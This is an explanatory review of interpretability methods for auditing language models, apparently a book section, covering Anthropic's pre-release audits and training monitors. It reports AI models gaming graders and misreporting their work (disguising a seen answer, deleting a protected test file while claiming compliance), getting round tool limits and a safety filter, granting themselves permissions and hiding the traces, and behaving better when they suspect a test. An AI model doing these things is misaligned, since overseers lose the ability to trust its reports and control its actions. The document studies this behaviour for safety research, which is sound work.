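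Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the two methods again, using an improved language-model method and different measures. They object to judging a hypothesis only by the size of the difference. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs of answers and always picks the right model gets the same score, 10 points, as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time and wrong 45%. They therefore report separately how often a hypothesis applies and how often it is right, using 500 prompts that neither method had seen.

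The two methods were about equal on these measures, but they picked up different kinds of differences. For example, one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables in 0.7% of its answers and another in 13.9%. The language model reported that the newer version used tables to organise information, while the SAE method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols used to draw tables.

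The same thing happened when Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The language model described the fine-tuned version's advice as unethical, dangerous or harmful. One of the SAE method's hypotheses was that the fine-tuned version used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harm. The SAE method did detect a tendency toward aggressive, high-growth strategies, but only the language model detected that the fine-tuned version made up facts and that its answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496.

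A more general description is usually more useful for finding character traits. A person can get from "more connecting words" to "gives harmful advice" by reading the examples, but the language model's description is already at that level. The SAE still costs less when there are many models to compare, and it may be better at catching small habits of style that a language model would leave out. Kempf and colleagues could only score the differences that each method reported, so their results don't show which method missed more.

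Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. They detected that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which were side effects of the fine-tuning. Neither could detect the assumption because it never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Cywiński and colleagues had done much better using SAE features from inside similar models, but their auditor was looking specifically for the user's gender.

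## Searches in pre-release audits of Claude models

A developer comparing two versions of its own model can use a single SAE for both. Anthropic did this in September 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, using snapshots of the model (copies saved at different points in training). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a public report on the model's abilities and safety tests, this was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals that the company knew of.

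Most of the audit ended up being about evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in tests than it is.

### The features that rose

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. The researchers then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts. Four sets tempted the model to misbehave, for example by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. One of these, the synthetic honeypots, contained invented scenarios similar to some used in training. Other sets tested for sycophancy or asked for the model's opinions, and two served as controls. For each set, the researchers averaged every feature's strength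 over all tokens and ranked the features by how much this average rose from the early snapshot to the final model.

The table shows where five features ranked among the ten that rose most on each of the four tempting sets. A dash means the feature wasn't in the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
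| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic took the first four features as evidence that the model had come to represent these scenarios as artificial. For the honeypots, the researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't have caused the rise. Features hardly changed on the control set of ordinary documents. They changed a lot on generic chat questions, but most of the features that changed there represented the format of a conversation.

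The researchers' judgement also shaped this result. A language model labelled most features, but people wrote the labels for all five in the table, based on the texts that activate each feature and the words it makes the model more likely to write. For the first feature, these words include "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". None of the labels mentions a test, so concluding that the model suspects it is being tested requires a further inference. That inference is much easier for someone who has already seen the model say so.

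The sexual roleplay feature shows how much the choice of features mattered. It was in the top ten on three of the four sets and came first on financial crimes, but Anthropic left it out of its features of interest. It may respond to roleplay in general, which would fit the explanation about artificial scenarios. But a searcher with no explanation in mind would have no obvious reason to choose "fictional content", which made only one list, over this feature. Many of the other features on the lists concerned things like colons in data files, C# code and Japanese characters.

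Anthropic also looked at the features that had fallen most. On the tempting scenarios, these included a feature for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters and another for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs, which suggests that training had made the model better behaved, not just more suspicious. On the questions about opinions, a feature for AI self-reflection fell most. Anthropic suggests that training may have made the model less inclined to reflect when asked about itself. This is the closest the search came to finding a trait nobody had listed, but it is only a possible interpretation of one feature. No features for deception or secrecy stood out among the changes, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

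### What the model had already said

Claude Sonnet 4.5 often said that it was being tested. Such remarks, or related refusals, appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor, an agent that plays out scenarios with the model. When a simulated user kept reversing their political opinions, the model replied, "I think you're testing me". Two outside organisations also saw the trait in late snapshots of the model, without using sparse autoencoder features.

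| Tester | Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute: unprompted remarks about being evaluated | 16.6% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Apollo Research, a nonprofit: unambiguous references to being evaluated | 58% | not given | 22% |

Anthropic says it concentrated on evaluation awareness because both the model's remarks about tests and the related internal representations had become more common during training. The search found a possible internal basis for this behaviour and showed that this basis was active before the model wrote anything. It didn't reveal a new trait, since people had already seen the behaviour.

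When the UK institute asked the snapshot directly whether a situation was a test, the snapshot did about as well as earlier models. Anthropic concludes that the ability to recognise tests may have been present near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. It expects the behaviour is related to wider safety training on similar scenarios.

Anthropic also compared versions of the model without using a dictionary. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between a newer and an older model:

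amplified score = newer score + α × (newer score − older score)

If the newer model gives a word a score of 2 and the older model gives it 1, setting α to 1 raises the score to 3. The researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4 this way. The amplified model said more often, and often earlier in its reply, that it was being tested. In one scenario, the amplified model recognised the test but the ordinary one didn't.

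Amplification also made the model blunter. It sometimes answered a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this comes from its efforts to reduce sycophancy, and warns that taking those efforts too far could make a model rude. This method doesn't require anyone to name a trait or label a feature, and bluntness is arguably a less expected finding than anything on the feature lists. Anthropic also ran 30 open-ended investigations in which an agent looked for worrying or surprising behaviour, and most reported nothing.

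### Suppressing the features

The search was more useful for experiments. If the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test, suppressing that suspicion should make it behave worse. The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the features from the search, and six were features they found by other means, such as checking which were active when the model said it was being tested. The other four were contrastive directions, each made from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

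| Test | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model much less likely to say that it was being tested, but only some of the suppressions made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features by the same amount. Remarks about tests fell less, and the model never misbehaved. Disturbing the model is therefore unlikely to explain the increase in misbehaviour alone.

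Another possible explanation is that a feature that promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" helps the model notice wrongdoing as well as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions could mix evaluation awareness with ethics, but thinks this unlikely because neither the features nor the prompts appear to be about good behaviour. One of its transcripts supports this view, because the model could still recognise a violation with the feature for fake content suppressed. It trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while writing that doing so broke the rules.

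Contrastive directions worked too. In a further experiment with 50 of the auditor's scenarios, only two directions clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the feature for fake content, and the other was the contrast between fictional and real scenarios, which was made from two short sentences. The experiment doesn't show whether features or contrastive directions are better, because the researchers scaled them differently.

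When the steered model misbehaved, it mostly complied with harmful instructions or went along with a leading scenario, and it rarely pursued bad aims of its own. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its principles. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the final model behaved at least as well as its predecessors. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering, and in some cases it misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4 in honeypot tests.

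To see whether the features also matter without steering, the researchers sampled ten replies from the earlier snapshot to each of the 100 honeypot prompts. Among replies that didn't mention a test, the strengths of the four features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. The features probably contribute to good behaviour on these tests but explain little of it.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview's training

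Anthropic used SAE features differently with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it made available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes a system that used these features to monitor transcripts during training. The researchers began with a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. They generated pairs of contrasting texts for each concept and used them to pick out matching features. They later added notable features they had come across while studying individual transcripts.

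The system recorded the highest strength each feature reached in each sampled training transcript. It flagged a transcript if any feature's highest strength was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. This produces many false alarms when there are many features. For example, 50 independent features would together flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395). Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People read the most worrying of the rest.

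The first three episodes in the table came from this system. The last two came from transcripts of Anthropic's internal use of early versions, which researchers examined to explain bad behaviour.

| What the model did | Features active at the time |
|---|---|
| Looked for files on how its work would be scored | Strategic manipulation |
| Got round a limit on the tools it could use | Stealthy investigation, bypassing security |
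| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Gave itself extra permissions and removed the traces | Malware, strategic manipulation, concealment |
| Used an answer it had seen by accident and disguised the fact | Cheating, privileged information, avoiding suspicion |

Most of the features in the first three rows fit concepts Anthropic named beforehand. Strategic manipulation is a kind of deception, and bypassing security is unsafe behaviour. Guilt isn't on the list, so that feature may have come from the texts about distress or from later inspection, but Anthropic doesn't say which. The researchers found the features in the last two rows by looking at what was active in transcripts they already had.

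The guilt episode is the best argument for this kind of monitoring. The deletion tool was missing because of a mistake in the training scenario, and emptying the files was a valid solution, so checking the result would have revealed no problem. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. But the feature's activity doesn't prove that the model felt guilty, or even that it judged its own action to be wrong.

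In the cover-up cases, a reader could detect the concealment from the model's own words, without using features. In the first, it called the method "sneaky". In the second, it wrote that its stated margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features were more informative about what happened before the second cover-up. None of the worrying ones was active when the model wrote the query that exposed the answer, but several became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic reasonably takes this as a sign that the exposure was an accident.

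In another case, features for secrecy and evasion were active although the text mentioned neither. A safety filter had blocked part of a script, and the model planned a way around it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text, produced descriptions suggesting that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the evasion but didn't show that the model thought it was doing something wrong. Someone who saw only the feature labels would probably have judged the episode more harshly.

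### Explaining destructive actions

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took actions that were hard to undo, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete. To find out why, researchers cut real transcripts off just before such an action and steered the model as it continued each transcript many times. They steered with SAE features and with contrastive directions for emotions and personality traits.

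Steering with emotion directions had an effect that Anthropic calls "somewhat unexpected". Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. The researchers used supervised directions for emotions they had named in advance, but few people would have predicted the link between positive emotions and destructive actions.

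SAE features sometimes had effects that their labels didn't suggest. In one transcript, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. Turning this feature down made the model search less, because it used ordinary means to do the task. Turning it up also made the model search less, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it. Another developer who saw the feature become more active during training might be unable to tell whether the model had become more reckless or more careful.

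Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased during the model's post-training, while deception and destructive actions fell modestly. When Anthropic tried to explain these changes, it found no clear link between the features that rose or fell and the features that affected behaviour in steering experiments. A feature's effects could also change during training. Searching the training data for particular phrases and commands sometimes worked better. These findings are a reason for caution about the Sonnet 4.5 lists, which ranked features by how much they had changed.

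### Awareness that a model doesn't put into words

Between these two audits, Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 and made more use of NLAs. Early versions of the model sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native speaker of that language, even before anything in the prompt suggested it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. The descriptions helped them find the cause of a behaviour they already knew about.

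In another case, a calculator-like tool returned 492 instead of 491, and the model ignored the result and reported the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand. SAE feature attributions, used here as a check, supported this, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned its result.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. They tested seven alignment evaluations and nine tests of ability. For each reply, they described the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens and had a language model judge whether any description referred to a test. If one did, they counted the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic judge 97% of the time.

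By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it was being tested. It said this in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a blackmail scenario.

A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so rare errors can inflate these figures. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test for no good reason, about 4.9% of transcripts would count as aware (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). In a control set of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, two (4%) were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate of flagging in such work could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, so a result just above 5% on a single evaluation is weak evidence of awareness.

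The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail scenario it detected less awareness than the model expressed in words, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. And a model can recognise a well-known benchmark without suspecting a trap. On a standard programming test, for instance, the descriptions sometimes included the test's name.

Three experiments support the overall finding. The measure was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards representing its situation as a test, and fell when they steered it the other way. It also fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations whose prompts Claude rewrote to be more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure is useful for comparing situations but doesn't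 show how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but they object that the question could prompt the model to draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while replying, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are fair. However, the researchers didn't report a comparison of the two methods, so it is unclear how much of this awareness asking would have revealed.

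For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed scenarios that mentioned testing, then read descriptions at the marker that opens each of the model's turns. In the automated audits, 7.6% of the remaining turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns of ordinary coding work showed any. Unspoken awareness was especially high in some scenarios, including those with threatened shutdowns and those with highly autonomous agents, but the model didn't obviously behave better in these than in others.

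Anthropic again suppressed evaluation awareness, this time using three supervised contrastive directions instead of SAE features. The model became somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, but power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. By the time of this audit, Anthropic was also measuring evaluation awareness with descriptions, so neither the measurement nor the suppression depended on the SAE.

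In two training transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader, which the dictionary missed. The model wrote nothing about being graded in either transcript. In the first, it broke an instruction about which tools to use and added a line of code stating that it had complied. In the second, it deleted a test file that it had been told not to modify, and the descriptions mentioned a grader at about 10% of tokens. SAE features for rule-breaking were active during the deletion, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. It suspects that the dictionary was too small to include one.

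The descriptions could be wrong, because NLAs invent details. In the second case, the prompt also described how the model would be rewarded, so a verbaliser's mention of grading might reveal little about the model. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because they recur so often, but it didn't test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a toy version of such a test on Opus 4.6. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, so in this case the description had captured something that affected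 the answer.

### The change of priorities in 2026

Anthropic still examines its models' internals before release. Its November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with different safeguards, has a section on this white-box work (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Work on dictionaries also continued in 2026. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) included the SAEs discussed earlier, which were trained on whole turns of conversation.

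But Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its aims. Lindsey (December 2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly been trying to understand models fully by breaking them into components, and was now concentrating on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to how they solve problems. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to explain real incidents, which usually means starting from a known behaviour and looking for its cause.

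According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving workable. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The team is also developing other ways to read activations. One, described in Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026), uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing, without a learned dictionary.

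Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. OpenAI's searches of GPT-4o had a different purpose from Anthropic's audits, since they mostly examined models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

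## Why a search misses traits or reports false ones

When Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file against its instructions, Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader and suspected that the sparse autoencoder's dictionary was too small to include one. A small dictionary is one of several reasons a search can miss a trait, but a larger one gives searchers more chances to report a trait that isn't there.

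### How often a concept has to occur

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of size on Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables), estimated how often each occurred in the SAEs' training text, and checked which ones had features. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having a feature when

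frequency ≈ 1 / (number of features that are not dead)

The largest dictionary had 34 million features, but only about 12 million were live, so a concept had to occur about once in 12 million tokens, or once in roughly a hundred novels, to get its own feature. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features, some 80 times as many. Claude could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

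Most public dictionaries are much smaller. If the rule carries over, a dictionary with 16,384 features will mainly cover concepts that occur at least once in 16,000 tokens. Sarcasm may well be that common, but one of the traits planted in AuditBench, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, is surely rarer.

Whether the dictionary has a feature for a trait depends on how often the concept comes up in text, not how often the model shows the trait, so it could lack a feature for a habit the model shows in every conversation. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude's training text or the SAE's mattered more, because the two were very similar. Searches for the reward-model objective failed with an SAE trained without the incriminating documents, which suggests that the SAE's training text matters a great deal.

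The reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A rare trait might also be spread over several ordinary features, as the persona vectors were.

Even an SAE with enough entries may not find the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries. The most common features were active in about one activation in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, which uses the TopK rule, recovered 43%.

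In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) ran a larger test with 16,384 known features, many of them correlated or nested inside one another. No type of SAE performed perfectly, and the type with the most accurate features reconstructed the activations poorly. Both tests used activations designed to fit the assumptions behind SAEs, so real models are probably harder.

### Splitting and absorption

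Even a common concept may not have a single feature that covers it. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Splitting is mostly an inconvenience, because anyone who reads the two labels can see what they have in common.

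Absorption is more serious because it leaves gaps that the label doesn't reveal. Another dictionary for the same model has a feature that is active on tokens starting with "S", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part, the "short" feature no longer had a significant effect on how the model named the word's first letter.

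The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length one, and the activation for "short" contains one unit of each. Two features, one for each direction, reconstruct it with strengths that add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the general "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short".

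Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and warn that it makes features unreliable for tracking bias or deception. Deception comes in many kinds, so narrower features could easily absorb parts of it. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that general deception features stayed inactive during most of the lies in their party game. Absorption would explain this, though they didn't test for it.

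A more hopeful account comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of concepts, or atoms, with only a few active at once. Let p₁ be the frequency of the most common atom, p₂ that of the next, and so on. They prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained dictionary with m entries recovers atom i if

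pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …)

where C is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the atoms too rare to be among the top m. Larger dictionaries make this sum smaller, so they recover rarer atoms. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only about twice as many atoms. SAEs did considerably better than this in simulations.

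The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting should return in large enough dictionaries. In one test, a feature for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg let the smaller dictionaries use more features per text, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features causes much of the splitting. If that holds generally, a big enough dictionary could have a reliable feature for deception as well as features for its varieties. But they tested embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They did not test the activations inside a chat model's layers.

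### Different dictionaries from the same data

Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features, so a search of one may miss features that the other contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of the two SAEs as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features by this measure. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

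Training more SAEs helped, but in a set of nine, about 35% of an SAE's features were still missing from all eight others. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would be missing (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Evidently, some features appear nearly every time while others almost never do. This is a problem for trait searches because many unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well.

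Common features seem to be more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the feature directions in a 4,096-entry dictionary had matches in each of five larger ones, and that common features were more likely to persist. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions. Dictionary size may explain part of the difference between these figures and Paulo and Belrose's, because smaller dictionaries contain mostly common features, and Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between smaller dictionaries.

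The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with both amounts of data. A developer who checks only reconstruction error could therefore think an SAE was finished when most of its features would still change with more data.

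Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that vary between runs contribute little to reconstruction and fall within groups of directions that do recur. Different runs may therefore be dividing the same information differently. The division still matters to someone reading labels, because one run may have a clear feature for flattery while another spreads the same information over three features that nobody would connect with flattery.

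### Finds that arise by chance

A large dictionary also produces false finds. Suppose a developer compares 100,000 features before and after training, and none of them has changed. If the developer counts any difference with a p-value below 0.001 as a change, about 100 features will pass by chance (100,000 × 0.001). A language model will give most of them a label, and a few of the labels are likely to sound worrying.

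The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which the study of concealing and confessing replies also used. It divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 100,000, or 0.0000005, so the chance of any false find is at most 5%. But it also excludes real but modest changes, especially in features that are rarely active.

A less strict alternative is to limit the share of finds that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this for features that might help a small model tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method gives each feature a decoy, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. A feature counts as a find only if it predicts the outcome better than its decoy by a large enough margin. With a target of at most 10% false finds, 129 of 512 features passed.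 Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% were noise is too strong, because a feature can also fail if it is redundant or if its effect is too weak to detect in the sample. The test also covered only the 512 most active of about 32,000 features, so it left out most of the rare ones.

Statistical corrections can't remove every false finding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Its demonstration uses a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Some of the model's activations were weakly correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. But a classifier trained on the same activations also predicted whether reviews were positive with better-than-chance accuracy. Such a result can be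 statistically sound and still show nothing about what a trained model has learned.

Similarly, a label that predicts a feature's activity well is poor evidence that the feature is a real unit of the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. Labels predicted activity almost as well in these SAEs as in ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90. The comparison is slightly weaker than it sounds because, in one version, the directions could still move towards real concepts. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which still let it reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point.

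### Many leads for each trait

In most trait searches, a person or a language model reads a list of feature labels and decides which to follow up, without a final significance test. Suppose 5 of 5,000 features are relevant to a trait, and the reviewer catches 90% of the relevant features but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The reviewer will flag four or five relevant features (0.9 × 5 = 4.5) and about 100 irrelevant ones (0.02 × 4,995 ≈ 100). Even with a reviewer this accurate, a flagged feature has only about a 4% chance of being relevant.

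The comparison of Llama and Qwen had a similar outcome, with only five useful features among the 602 that Claude flagged.

A second, independent test helps a lot. If steering confirms 80% of the relevant features and wrongly confirms 5% of the others, between three and four real finds remain alongside about five false ones. But searchers often stop once they have a feature with an alarming label and one striking reply produced by steering it. With a hundred false leads to try, finding one such reply isn't very surprising.

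### Labels that describe the wrong thing

These calculations assume that the labels are accurate, but they often aren't. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases where a model's description of a feature scored badly against the existing automatic label. A poor automatic label caused the low score in 43.5% of them. One label described technical terms, but the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Because these were all low-scoring cases, the error rate for ordinary labels is probably lower.

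An accurate label may not identify a single feature, because several features can share it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. About 82% shared their exact label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". These figures combine two models and many layers, and the most common labels are all about grammar, so labels for character traits in a single dictionary might overlap less. But features that share a label like "deception" may also be active on different texts and have different effects. The usual tests don't penalise shared labels, because they check only whether a label predicts its own feature. McCann suggests also testing whether a label can distinguish its feature from similar ones, which would take roughly 32 times as much computation.

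For character traits, the most important error is mistaking a topic for a disposition. A feature's strength depends on a single activation, so it can show that the text is about betrayal at that point. A disposition is a pattern across situations, such as lying when telling the truth would be a disadvantage.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show that features chosen by contrasting texts with and without a behaviour can respond to particular words instead of the behaviour. They took the 100 features whose activity differed most between step-by-step reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature, such as "wait", into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the features became active. For the rest, a language model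 wrote texts without reasoning that activated the features and reworded real reasoning so that they stayed inactive, and no feature passed every test.

They trace this partly to the sparsity penalty. Suppose every example of a behaviour contains the same cue, with a strength of 3, while the behaviour is spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.3 in each. The cue and the behaviour have equal length, because √(100 × 0.3²) = 3. With perpendicular directions and λ = 1, the penalty lowers every strength by 0.5 and sets anything below 0.5 to zero. This leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes all 100 parts of the behaviour. Flattery has obvious cues, such as "what a brilliant question", but the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong can take thousands of forms. A feature called "sycophancy" could therefore track compliments and miss this more harmful tendency.

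Ma and colleagues studied reasoning rather than character, and their definition is strict. A feature that responds mainly to cues may still be a useful monitor if the cues nearly always accompany the trait.

### Choosing features that sound worrying

The estimate that a reviewer catches 90% of relevant features also assumes that those features look relevant. Suppose 20 features contribute to a trait, but only five have alarming labels. The reviewer will catch four or five of these. If the other 15 look harmless, the reviewer will flag them 2% of the time and will probably find none. The final report will then contain only the parts of the trait that the reviewer already associated with danger, even though the SAE was not trained to find particular traits.

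Several features described earlier would probably not have survived such a review.

| What the trait looks like in a list | Feature | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| A way of writing | First-person narrative, in GPT-4o | Steering with it caused misalignment |
| A good quality that has weakened | Neutral explanations for consumers, in GPT-4o | Restoring it nearly removed misalignment |
| Tone and formatting | Formal or technical writing, in Llama 3.1 8B | It was the closest match to the hallucination vector |
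| An unrelated subject | Chemistry, in Llama 3.3 70B | It was active when the model exploited planted biases |

At this step, reviewers are especially likely to miss traits that nobody has listed. They can recognise malice or flattery from a label because people have long worried about those traits, but they may not see that a new kind of trait matters, even if its label is accurate.

Vetter and colleagues found that choosing features by label is still much better than choosing at random. But they were looking for more of what earlier searches had found, and labels help most with that.

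### Possible remedies

Ranking features by their causal effect does not rely on their labels at first, and it can favour more abstract features than ranking by activity does. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two features with the largest effect on the next word represented sadness and a wish to be alone. Ranking by activity kept the wish to be alone but replaced sadness with features for the words "be" and "alone".

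However, searchers must choose an outcome before they can measure an effect, as Wang and colleagues did with misalignment. For an unknown trait, they could steer with each candidate feature, have a language model describe how the replies differ from unsteered ones, and reveal the labels only afterwards. With 1,000 features and 20 prompts, that requires 20,000 replies, which is feasible. The prompts would still limit which traits could appear. Turning a feature down can also miss real causes, because other parts of the network may compensate.

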